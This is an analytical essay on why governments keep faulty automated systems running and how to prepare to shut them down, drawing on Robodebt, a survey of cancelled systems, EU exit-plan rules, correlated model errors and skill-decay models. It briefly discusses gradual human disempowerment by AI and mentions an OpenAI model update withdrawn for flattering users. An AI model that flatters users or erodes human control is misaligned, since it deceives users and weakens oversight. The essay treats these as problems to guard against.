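Pressure from an adversary is a weaker reason to keep using a faulty AI system when the enemy can find the fault too. If soldiers notice that the other side's drones ignore lorries under a certain kind of netting, they will put that netting on every lorry they have. Suppose this raises the monthly losses of the country with the faulty drones from 12 to 25, while its losses would be 20 if it alone stopped using them. It should then stop, even if the enemy does not. Its commanders may not know that the enemy has noticed the fault, since the enemy has good reason to keep quiet about it.

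## Why governments keep faulty systems, and what makes them stop

Robodebt, an automated Australian government scheme, demanded welfare money back from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom did not owe it. Government lawyers had questioned its legality before it started, but the people with the authority to stop it let it run for more than four years. The government could not cite an enemy threat, as armed forces at war can when they keep a faulty system running. Stopping the scheme would have deprived nobody of a service, and staff already knew how to check cases by hand.

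### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt was software that applied a fixed rule, with no machine learning. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held totals for longer periods, often a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights and compared this average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to show that their report was correct. If they couldn't, the Department of Human Services demanded money back.

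In an invented example, a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit of 500 dollars each time. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100 dollars a fortnight. The software spreads her 26,000 dollars over the whole year, at 1,000 dollars a fortnight, and calculates her debt as

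$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = 5{,}850.$$

She owes nothing, but the demand comes to 6,435 dollars with the 10 percent penalty that the department often added. The rule works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

Before Robodebt, staff seldom averaged incomes, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and some other evidence that the pay had been regular. They also asked employers for information. Robodebt instead left recipients to find evidence of their pay from up to five years earlier. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* show that it also worked on a much larger scale. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 files for each of the first three tax years that the scheme covered, while Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 possible overpayments from the same years.

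The department had good reason to expect errors. In 2014 it found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

### Five years of warnings

Lawyers at a second department, Social Services, advised in November 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The Attorney-General's Department and the National Anti-Corruption Commission record later warnings and the official response.

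| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Government lawyers advise against averaging | The proposal goes to Cabinet without mentioning it |
| Mid-2015 | About 60 percent of people in a pilot don't reply, so averages would decide their debts | The scheme starts on 1 July, and a written brief on the pilot never reaches the head of the department |
| January 2017 | Public criticism peaks | The department pauses the online system, changes it and resumes |
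| March 2017 | A tribunal decides that averaging is not enough evidence of a debt | The department neither appeals nor gives up averaging |
| April 2018 | Terry Carney, a law professor who had ruled on such a case, publishes a critical article | The department's chief lawyer assures its new head that the scheme is lawful |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that parts of the averaging process break the law | The government stops relying on averages alone |

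The tribunal's March 2017 decision helped the person who had brought the case. An appeal might have led to a court judgment that settled the question for everyone. Without that judgment, the department could treat the decision as a single lost case, and it kept using averages for another 32 months.

In 2019 a university student challenged the Robodebt scheme in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. Unlike critics and journalists, a court could make the government defend the legal basis of a debt and accept the ruling. In November the government announced it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes. The scheme was found unlawful by the court late that year and ended in 2020, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

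The Australian government repaid 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off 1.751 billion dollars in debts. The Conversation puts the repayments at 751 million. The Prime Minister speaks of more than 500,000 victims, a figure that may include people who received a demand but never paid.

Compensation took much longer. The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and distributed about 112 million dollars in 2022. The victims' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, after a public inquiry uncovered new evidence. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million, which the Attorney-General told Parliament would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history (Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice*). The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New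 robodebt class action settlement* says that people who chose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped using averaging.

### Savings that the budget already counted

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) traced much of the delay in stopping the scheme to money. Ministers wanted savings from welfare, and officials designed Robodebt to deliver them. Cabinet's spending committee approved the scheme in March 2015 as part of the budget. The government later extended it to more tax years and relied on the expected savings in its plan to balance the budget. The Commission concluded that, with so much attention on savings targets, it was, in the words of the Attorney-General's Department, "never an option to stop".

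If a scheme is due to save 300 million dollars next year, a minister who stops it has to find that money elsewhere before the next budget. If she continues it and it turns out to be unlawful, the refunds may cost more, but they come years later and probably out of another minister's budget. Until a court rules otherwise, money that the government has wrongly collected also counts as a success in the accounts. Most of the 475 million dollars in new Robodebt compensation will come from budgets of the government that replaced the scheme's creators in 2022.

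The savings forecast for Robodebt was too high. Officials had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer questions from the public. But once the forecast was in the budget, officials had to explain any shortfall, which gave them a reason to push for more reviews.

Alan Tudge, the minister in charge of the department in 2017, believed that Cabinet's decision bound him to continue. The Royal Commission accepted that he believed this, but pointed out that he could still have investigated the problems and taken them to a more senior minister.

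### The cost of admitting the fault

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined Robodebt in early 2017. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, then handed it over with the false explanation that the scheme had changed in response. The Ombudsman relied on assurances from the departments he was investigating, and reported in April that Robodebt complied with the law. Both departments cited his report to defend the scheme, so an inquiry that could have ended Robodebt helped to keep it going.

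The Royal Commission found other attempts to avoid unwelcome answers. It concluded that the head of Human Services had halted an internal request for legal advice because the answer might reach the Ombudsman, and that she had decided the department should not receive a critical report that the consultancy PwC had almost finished.

There is strong evidence that officials hid the legal problem, but conclusions about each official's motives need some caution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that one official had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading colleagues in 2015, and another by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including the former head of the department and Scott Morrison, the minister who had taken the proposal to Cabinet. It was deciding whether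 particular acts were corrupt, not re-examining the scheme as a whole.

Nobody has to be corrupt for silence to seem the safer choice. Say that an official discovers a fault in a project she helped to build. Admitting it now would damage her career by an amount $d$. If she says nothing, there is a chance $q$ that the fault comes out while people can still blame her, and the damage is then $k$ times as large. Silence costs her less whenever

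$$qkd < d, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{1}{k}.$$

If exposure is twice as damaging as admission, an official will keep quiet about a mistake unless she thinks exposure is more likely than not. Heavier penalties for concealment make exposure more damaging, and protecting people who report their own mistakes makes admission less damaging. Either change means she will admit the mistake at a lower risk of exposure.

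Waiting also makes it harder for an official to admit a mistake later, because she then has to explain why she said nothing earlier. The Royal Commission saw this problem in the case of the department's chief lawyer, whom the National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared of corrupt conduct. In 2018 a new head of the department, who had played no part in creating Robodebt, asked the lawyer, "Did we make an error?" A frank answer would have raised the question of why she had not given the same advice in 2017, which an outside lawyer would not have had to explain. The lawyer said there had been no error. Replacing the head of a department therefore helps less if the newcomer has to rely on advisers who were there before.

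Junior staff had less to lose from an admission, but nobody above them acted on what they said. Colleen Taylor, who worked on welfare compliance, raised concerns with her superiors in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. Another worker told a journalist that the system was producing wrong debts. Tudge dictated a reply within 15 minutes of hearing of this, and it did not mention wrong debts.

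### Harm to people with little influence

The repayments averaged about 1,960 dollars a person. For someone on benefits, that can be several weeks' rent, but it is far less than a lawyer would charge to take the government to court. Most people therefore had no sensible way to fight a false debt beyond sending in old payslips, even though their combined losses totalled hundreds of millions of dollars. A class action solves this problem by combining many small claims, but lawyers did not file the first one until November 2019.

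The demands also pressured people to pay before anyone had checked the debt properly. The department could deduct money from current benefits, take tax refunds or send debt collectors. When some people complained in public, the government used information about them in the media to discredit the criticism. The Royal Commission called Tudge's part in this an abuse of his power.

Some people with alleged debts died by suicide. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two deaths that relatives had linked to the scheme. According to the Attorney-General's Department, neither department reviewed the whole scheme in response to such deaths. A case review can show whether staff followed the procedure for one person, but it won't reveal that the procedure itself is wrong.

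A case from Boston shows how much faster people with more influence can get a result. School officials introduced an algorithm to plan bus routes, partly to make pick-up times fairer across the city. They had not consulted parents, many of whom protested that the new timetable would disrupt their lives. The officials dropped the system and began working out new schedules with them. The parents may have been right about the disruption, but the old timetable disadvantaged other families, who may have found it harder to organise a protest.

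### Suppliers and loyal users

Lobbying by suppliers matters more where a government has bought a system. It does not explain Robodebt, which the department's own staff invented. The American state of Indiana paid a company to automate decisions about food stamps and medical benefits, and thousands of people wrongly lost their support. The state was still tied to the company by contract, and the two sued each other. South Korea's textbook publishers also went to court after the government changed its policy. The threat of a lawsuit can delay a shutdown even if the supplier would lose, because a minister may prefer to leave the case to her successor.

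Users can resist too, as some Pentagon staff did by delaying the removal of Claude. Consumers resisted on a larger scale in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, GPT-5. Many users objected, some because they had become emotionally attached to the old model, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days.

OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o in April of that year. Users may like a system partly because of its fault, so their loyalty is poor evidence that it works well. A pupil may prefer a tutor that gives away the answers, and a doctor may prefer an alarm that rarely goes off. Complaints can still reveal a real loss, for example when a disabled pupil can't use the replacement. A school or hospital should find out what people would lose before it decides whether the complaints are a reason to delay the shutdown.

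OpenAI could easily reverse its decision because it still had the model and had removed it to simplify its product, not because of a dangerous fault. A health minister who removes a dangerous system should expect similar protests, but cannot safely respond by restoring it.

### What 61 cancelled systems had in common

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) carried out the widest survey of such decisions, *Automating Public Services*. They looked for automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites, mostly in 2020. They then studied 12 cases in detail and interviewed 23 people.

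Of the 61 systems identified, governments had stopped 31 after putting them into use. Another nine ended after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition that the authorities may never have used. Police and courts accounted for 32 of the 61 cases, and welfare fraud detection for 12. Only four were in education and one in health, and none were in the armed forces.

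Most cancellations had several causes. The most common was a government's own doubt that the system worked, which played a part in 31 cases. Criticism from civil society contributed to 26, critical reporting to 24 and legal action to 19. Governments' concerns about privacy, bias or fairness were a factor in 13 cases, and critical official reviews in 12. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after an official review or a legal challenge, which is consistent with how Robodebt ended.

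According to the dates in Redden and colleagues' case studies, some systems lasted two years and others much longer. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used software that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI ran from 2014 until a court ruled against it in 2020. Los Angeles police used PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, for about 11 years.

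The list contains only systems that governments cancelled or paused, so it can't be used to determine what makes cancellation more likely. Critical reporting contributed to 39 percent of these cases. If another 600 systems stayed in use and 39 percent of them had also drawn critical reports, the cancellation rate would be about 9 percent with or without such reports, and the reporting would have made no difference. If only 5 percent of those 600 had drawn critical reports, the rate would be 44 percent with such reports and 6 percent without. Telling these possibilities apart would require studying the systems still in use, but most governments keep no public list of them.

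Searching news reports also biases the survey towards systems that journalists wrote about. A hospital that quietly lets a contract expire may never appear. Eight of the ten legal challenges in the survey succeeded, but that rate may be too high, because a system that survives a lawsuit stays in use and is left off the list. The survey also predates the spread of chatbots in public services. It is good evidence that governments can stop automated systems, including ones they have used for years, but it doesn't measure how often they fail to.

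### Paying for the replacement

Some organisations would stop using a faulty system if they could afford to. The United States met this problem when it wanted telephone and internet companies to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers that it considers a security risk. A small rural company can't switch off its masts while it saves for new ones, because its customers would lose their telephone service. The government therefore set up a programme to reimburse smaller companies for removing and replacing the equipment.

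The same approach could work for hospitals and schools, but a ministry that can't pay the full cost would do better to fund some of them fully than all of them partly. Suppose ten hospitals each need £1 million to retrain staff and replace a faulty system, and the ministry has £4 million. If it gives each hospital £400,000, all ten may start and none may finish. It could instead pay in full for the four hospitals where the fault does most harm, and tell the other six when they will be funded.

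Hospitals that expect the ministry to pay for removing a faulty system have less reason to keep a fallback of their own. The ministry could reduce this problem by paying only hospitals that had kept some staff practised in working without it, but patients at the other hospitals need a safe service just as much. It is probably better to pay for the removal of a dangerous system everywhere and find another way to penalise managers who neglected their fallback.

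New equipment would not have helped with Robodebt, since there was little to replace. A closer equivalent would have been a promise from the finance ministry to release the minister from the promised savings if the scheme proved unlawful. She could then have stopped the scheme without a shortfall in her budget, although she would still have had to admit the mistake.

### Will stopping become harder?

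Two works from 2025 disagree about whether people will keep the power to withdraw AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and co-authors argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and officials. As AI takes over this work, people lose leverage, and each institution that relies on AI puts pressure on others to do the same. People could lose control this way without any single system rebelling. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread more like electricity did. Inventing a method is quick, but organisations need years or decades to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to find and correct faults.

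If the first view is right, the delay between a clear warning and a shutdown will grow as services depend more on AI, and eventually some systems will stay on even though almost everyone wants them off. If the second is right, hospitals and other high-risk services will usually still have a working alternative when a serious fault appears, so withdrawal will remain slow and expensive, but possible.

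So far the evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view somewhat better. Courts, auditors, journalists and voters have stopped many automated systems by ordinary means. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that handing decisions to AI is not enough to disempower people, who may still have the right to decide, other options, and institutions that can change the arrangement. But none of the cancelled systems was as hard to replace as triage software would be in a hospital without trained nurses, so these cases don't show what happens when people depend heavily on a system.

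Robodebt also gives some support to Kulveit and co-authors. The people who resisted it included a compliance worker, tribunal members, lawyers and a student. The scheme's designers wanted to involve as few staff as possible. If they had succeeded and software had also decided the appeals, fewer people could have noticed that the debts were false. The need to hire temporary staff to answer calls suggests that full automation was out of reach at the time, but better AI could answer most of those calls today.

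Governments do not always adopt technology slowly. Australia's Robodebt went from Cabinet approval to launch in just over three months. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a quick launch is different from deep dependence, and South Korea's little-used textbooks would support them. But even if they are right that technology spreads slowly, this only helps if officials act on what they learn. Australian officials had the legal advice for five years before they stopped Robodebt.

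## What must be in place before deployment

To stop Robodebt early, Australian officials would have had to find replacement savings and explain a mistake at the same time. A service can deal with problems like these more calmly before it deploys an AI system, when nobody's career depends on it, the old way of working still exists and the supplier still wants the contract. Each preparation takes resources and can fail. A tool that drafts letters needs very few of these preparations, while software that ranks emergency patients needs most of them.

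### A person, a trigger and a register

The easiest preparation is to name one person who can order a shutdown without asking permission, and a deputy to cover nights and holidays. This will occasionally lead to an unnecessary shutdown. The arrangement fails if that person is also responsible for delivering the savings expected from the system, so a hospital should choose, for example, its medical director rather than the manager who bought the software.

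That person also needs to know when to act. A board can agree on triggers before anyone has a reason to argue with the numbers. In the earlier example of the cancer aid, radiologists normally miss 10 percent of cancers. Suppose the hospital reviews every 100 confirmed cancers, about half a year's worth, and stops using the aid if radiologists missed 16 or more. If nothing is wrong, chance will set off this trigger in about 4 percent of reviews. If the aid has doubled the miss rate to 20 percent, the trigger will go off in about 87 percent of them. But if the rate has risen only to 12 percent, it will go off in 14 percent. A single hospital's trigger therefore reliably detects only large faults, and detecting small ones again requires pooled records.

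Managers can also explain away a trigger, for example by blaming an unusual winter. Where stopping would do harm, the trigger could instead require the board to decide within a week whether to shut the system down, and to publish its reasons.

A register lists every use of AI in the service, with the supplier and the other systems that depend on it. Somebody has to keep it current, a dull task that managers readily postpone. European financial firms tried out similar registers of their digital suppliers in 2024. According to ESMA (2024), the EU's securities regulator, almost 1,000 firms took part and only 6.5 percent of the registers passed every data check. Half of the others failed fewer than five of the 116 checks. Linklaters' *EU says good quality DORA registers are within reach* reports that 86 percent of the errors were missing mandatory information. The trial was voluntary, so later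 registers are probably better. But such checks can only find gaps in the entries that a firm has made, so a register could pass them all and still omit a script that a doctor wrote for a research project.

### What European banks have to plan

These registers are part of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025. If a critical or important function depends on a digital service bought from another company, DORA requires the firm to have an exit strategy. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving customers a worse service. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house.

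The firm must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. A more detailed EU regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *CDR 2024-1773 Article 10*, requires the plans to be realistic and account for long interruptions, poor service and an unexpected end to the contract.

DORA also requires the contract to provide for the return of the firm's data in an easily accessible format if the contract ends or the supplier goes bankrupt. For critical functions, the supplier must also keep the service running during an adequate transition period while the firm moves elsewhere.

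The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, gives more practical advice in a guide on cloud services. Before a system goes live, a bank should work out what it would cost to leave the provider and who would do each task. Staff should walk through the tasks in the exit plan to check that they can do them, and someone who didn't write the plan should judge whether it is feasible. The guide isn't binding, but supervisors will use it as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (2025).

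The ECB also recommends that the supplier's notice period be long enough for the bank to carry out its exit plan. A hospital that needs nine months to retrain its nurses would want nine months' notice. If its contract gives only three, the supplier could withdraw the system six months before the nurses are ready. A small hospital may have to pay more for a longer notice period, or a large supplier may refuse to negotiate.

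Even a good contract helps mainly with disputes and planned exits. A transition period is no use if the AI is too dangerous to keep running, and a supplier can't honour one if a government orders it to stop, as happened with Fable 5. The ECB warns that a cloud provider is technically able to cut off any customer at any time. It recommends that banks prepare for this, and for the extreme case where some or all of their cloud services are unavailable.

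It is too early to know how well the banks' plans would work. According to Libnanews' *Banks*, the ECB's priorities for 2027 to 2029 include examining whether banks can maintain or restore critical functions after losing a supplier, not just whether they have a contract.

### Changing the rules for hospitals, schools and armies

A bank that leaves a supplier usually moves its software and data elsewhere. DORA does not require the bank's staff to be able to do the software's work by hand, but a hospital's exit plan would have to provide for this. The plan should specify which nurses would rank patients, how many they could rank in a shift, and how long they could continue. The data the supplier returns should include the AI's past outputs and the inputs behind them, so that the hospital can trace past mistakes.

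Someone also has to check whether the hospitals' plans could all work at once. If ten hospitals each plan to hire the same 20 agency nurses, each plan could work alone, but not all of them can if a shared fault forces all ten to shut down their AI in the same week. DORA partly addresses this problem by letting European regulators designate a supplier as critical, based on how many financial firms depend on it and how hard it would be to replace, and then supervise it directly. They have named 19 companies so far, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. None is purely an AI company, but officials expect one to join the list, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. A health ministry could use the same criteria to identify AI models that too many hospitals share.

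Most schools are too small to negotiate with an AI company or test an exit plan, so the school authority would have to do both for them. The plan should follow the school year, because a transition period that ends in the summer is better than one twice as long that ends during exams.

DORA does not affect European Union member states' responsibility for defence and national security, so each country would have to write its own version for its army. A register of every AI system that an army depends on would be very useful to an enemy, so the army would have to keep it secret. An inspector with security clearance could check the plans and report to a parliamentary committee, though the public would have to trust both. An army must also assume that an enemy may attack the supplier, in which case nobody would be left to honour the transition period.

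### Why a second supplier can have the same fault

A second supplier protects well against outages. If two suppliers are each unavailable for 1 percent of the year, and their outages are unrelated, both are down at once for less than an hour a year, compared with 88 hours for one supplier. This calculation fails if both rent space in the same data centre, which is why the ECB tells banks to check for this. A second supplier also helps in a dispute, as the Pentagon learned after relying on a single model.

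The hospital has to pay for both contracts and test each new version of both models. It also needs software that lets it switch models without rebuilding everything around them. This software costs money to maintain and may limit staff to features that both models have. It can also give false confidence, because staff still have to retest their prompts with the new model, as with Maven. A hospital can do this retesting in advance by regularly sending part of its real work to the second model.

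A replacement model doesn't help if it has the same fault as the first. Two companies may train their models on similar medical records, in which doctors took chest pain in older patients too lightly. If a hospital replaces the first model because it ranks these patients too low, the second may also rank them too low.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They used two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and the other from 349. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Among the 349 models, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

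Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A hospital that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get two with unusually similar faults.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong. The study also didn't measure how often the second model fails on the cases the first gets wrong, which is what a hospital most needs to know. Suppose each model ranks 50 in every 1,000 patients wrongly. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second would be wrong about only two or three of the first model's 50. If it is wrong about 25 of them, switching leaves half of those patients no better off.

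*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared fault than they seem, because if three sensible forecasters each give an event an 80 percent chance and it doesn't happen, their errors are identical even though none of them did anything wrong.

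Using the second model to check the first is also risky. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Before signing a contract for the second model, a hospital should test it on the first model's known mistakes, using correct answers that did not come from an AI. For the faults that remain, the hospital needs people who can do the work without either model.

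### A model of how skills disappear

Those people may lose the skill if they never use it. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models this loss mathematically. The title comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise the populations that depend on it. In the model, better AI has a similar effect on human skill.

The model follows a person's skill, $H$, and the share of the work that the person delegates to AI, $D$. Both run from 0 to 1. Skill changes according to

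$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D.$$

The first part is learning, at a speed set by $\alpha$. People learn only from work they do themselves, hence the factor $(1-D)$, and they learn faster if they already know something. The small number $\varepsilon$ allows someone with no skill to start learning through training. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. Delegation follows

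$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma(K-H)(1-D)D + \delta D(1-D)\bar{D},$$

where $K$ is the AI's capability, $\bar{D}$ is the average delegation among colleagues, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set how strongly people respond to each. If the AI is better than a nurse, she delegates more and practises less. Her skill then falls further behind the AI's, which gives her another reason to delegate.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 workers who started with a skill of about 0.8. With $K$ below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 with $K$ at 0.85, and at 0.16 with $K$ at 0.90. They put the threshold, where skill falls most steeply, at about 0.85. They estimate $K$ by dividing an AI's test scores by those of human experts, and by this measure GPT-4 was already at about the threshold in March 2023. They acknowledge that test scores may overstate how well an AI does real work.

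The threshold is approximate. It moved between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 under different assumptions. In the equations alone, a fully skilled person who delegates nothing remains skilled at any $K$ below 1, and the lower threshold appears only when the simulation adds random variation. The threshold may also depend on the workers' starting skill of 0.8.

Recovery is slow because learning depends on existing skill. With the paper's standard values ($\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$) and the AI switched off, a half-skilled person learns about 25 times as fast as someone who starts from nothing. It is reasonable to expect something similar in hospitals, because a nurse who is out of practice can relearn from her own experience and from colleagues, but if every nurse has lost the skill, nobody is left to teach it.

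The paper gives conflicting figures for how long recovery takes. Its supplement puts the time to go from no skill to half at about 2,000 units, and the main text uses the word "centuries". Elsewhere the paper gives 77.8 units for recovery from almost complete loss. Solving the equation gives about 92 units from zero and 78 from a skill of 0.01, which supports the shorter time. The figure of 2,000 is too high because it leaves out how learning speeds up as skill returns. If a unit is a month, 2,000 units is 167 years and 78 units is six and a half. Even six and a half years would be far too long for a hospital with patients waiting, but someone who still had a skill of 0.4 would need only eight months to get back to 0.5.

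Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis, or the trap of near-permanent dependence. Both the threshold and the trap follow from the form of the equations. Support for the decay rates is also thin, because the researchers fitted each one to a single result. One of these results, the fall in detection in the Polish colonoscopy study, may have had other causes. They also fitted the model to 15 countries' mathematics scores, with internet use as a proxy for delegation, but they accept that this can't establish a cause.

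### How much practice is enough

The simulations also tested a rule that makes people do a fixed share of their work without AI. With $K$ at 0.90, the workers' skill ended at these levels:

| Share of work done without AI | Final skill |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.16 |
| 10 percent | 0.22 |
| 20 percent | 0.31 |
| 30 percent | 0.42 |
| 40 percent | 0.53 |

Park and colleagues recommend 20 percent, or one day a week, and say it preserves 92 percent more skill than no rule. But workers with no rule kept very little skill, and those under the 20 percent rule still lost over half of what they started with. Only the 40 percent rule kept workers above 0.5, which the researchers treat as the minimum for resilience. If the model is even roughly right, an annual drill does almost nothing to preserve skill, though it can still reveal that the paper forms are out of date.

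A hospital that can't have every nurse work 40 percent of their shifts without the AI might do better to concentrate the practice in a smaller group. If 100 nurses each work 10 percent of their shifts unaided, they are all at 0.22 in the model, which may be too low to be useful in an emergency. With the same number of unaided shifts, 25 nurses could practise 40 percent of the time and stay at 0.53. They couldn't replace all 100, but they could care for the most urgent patients in the first weeks and teach the others. This is an extrapolation, because everyone in the simulation followed the same rule.

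Practising without AI can also harm patients if the AI is good. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. A programme that screened 20,000 women a year without it for practice might therefore find 28 fewer cancers. It could avoid this by having radiologists write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. That takes longer than letting the AI go first, and radiologists may concentrate less if they know the AI will catch what they miss. But the patient gets the benefit of both, and the hospital gets a record of how well its radiologists do alone. Teachers could do the same by marking a few essays before they look at the software's grades.

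Staff also need to practice written procedures. A paper form may list the phone number of a department that has closed. The surest way to find such errors is to have someone use the form for a whole shift.

### What a reserve costs

Suppose a hospital group keeps a reserve of practised nurses, current forms and spare equipment for £4 million a year. In an unplanned shutdown, the reserve would save £60 million in cancelled treatment, emergency hiring and compensation. If $p$ is the yearly chance of such a shutdown, the reserve pays for itself when

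$$60p > 4, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{4}{60} \approx 6.7\%.$$

A yearly chance of 6.7 percent means roughly even odds of at least one shutdown during a ten-year contract. The board can't know the true chance, but it should count every possible cause, including a fault, a bankrupt supplier and a government order. The £60 million figure includes only money, so if the reserve would also prevent deaths, it is worth having even if a shutdown is less likely.

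A finance director might object that an unused reserve decays, or that a later board will cut it. The first objection is right if the reserve is never used, even for practice. If it loses a fifth of its value each year through lack of practice, after five years it would save only about £20 million. The hospital would then need a 20 percent chance each year of needing the reserve to justify the same £4 million, and cutting it might be sensible.

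The remedy is for the reserve's nurses to treat patients on ordinary shifts, including some shifts without the AI. Their unaided cases would also serve as a holdout.

A later board could still cut the reserve, because the cut saves money that year and may never cause harm. A regulator could make approval of the AI conditional on a successful test of the reserve within the past year. A hospital that let the reserve go would then lose the AI's savings. Such a rule can turn into a formality, so someone from outside the hospital should watch the test.

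### A question for ministers and hospital boards

A minister or board member can check these preparations without understanding the AI. They can ask how long the service can run with the AI off, and when anyone last tried running it that way.

Suppose a hospital estimates that it could manage without its AI for six weeks, but has tested this for only two days. If it would need nine months to buy and test a replacement, it is more than seven months short, even if the estimate is right. The board could pay for more trained nurses, arrange a faster replacement, or limit the AI to work that the existing nurses could take over.

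If nobody has tried running the ward without the AI, the board should arrange a test before the hospital extends the AI to another ward. The test should take place on an ordinary weekday with the usual staff, because a test on a quiet day with extra nurses would show little about how the ward would manage on a normal day. The AI can keep running out of the nurses' sight, with a doctor watching its output in case the nurses miss something urgent. Afterwards, the board should find out how many patients the nurses saw, how long those patients waited and which mistakes the nurses made.

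A minister could ask every hospital in the country the same question, and ask each one which agency it would call for extra nurses.

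## Deploying in stages

*Staged deployment* extends a system in steps, each of which depends on evidence from the step before. A health service might start with a few hospitals, go on to 20, and reach all 200 only if the results are good enough. This keeps some hospitals working the old way for longer, which is when a ward that uses the AI can most easily test working without it. Meanwhile, patients at the hospitals still waiting go without the AI's benefits, so the case for stages depends on what the service can learn by waiting.

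### What waiting is worth

Two papers from 1974 gave economists a way to work out the value of waiting before an irreversible decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too often. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out the advantage that a planner who waits can still act on new information when it arrives.

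Suppose a health ministry can launch an AI system everywhere now, or wait a year for the results of a small trial. There is an 80 percent chance that the system is sound, in which case it brings benefits worth £50 million in the first year and £200 million in later years. There is a 20 percent chance that it has a serious fault, which would cost £50 million in the first year and £300 million later, because by then hospitals could no longer do without it. In millions, the expected value of launching now is

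$$0.8 \times (50 + 200) - 0.2 \times (50 + 300) = 130.$$

This is well above zero, so the ordinary sum favours launching. But if the trial will reveal whether the fault exists, a ministry that waits launches only a sound system, and the expected value is

$$0.8 \times 200 = 160.$$

Waiting is better by £30 million, because the ministry gives up £30 million in expected benefits from the first year but avoids £60 million in expected losses later.

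If the ministry can remove the system after a year at a cost of £$R$ million, launching now is worth $190 - 0.2R$, which is more than 160 when $R$ is below 150. A service with a good fallback can therefore justify launching sooner, provided it would notice the fault within the year.

Delay also harms people. With the original figures, waiting loses more than it gains if the chance of a fault is below one in eight. A country that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 fewer cancers for each year it put off a system as good as the one in the Swedish breast-screening trial. Nobody can tell which women these are, so a minister who chooses to wait is unlikely to hear from them.

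Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information arrives whether or not anyone goes ahead with the project. But a health service can learn much of what it needs to know about an AI system only by using it, so the ministry has to deploy the system somewhere and then decide how widely to deploy it.

### Which faults appear in time

Suppose an AI system serves a country of 10 million people and has a fault that takes nine months to show, however many people it serves. If the government launches it everywhere at once, it exposes people to the fault for 7.5 million person-years (one person-year is one person served for one year). If it starts with 1 percent of the population for six months and then moves to 10 percent, the exposure in millions of person-years is

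$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.25 = 0.3,$$

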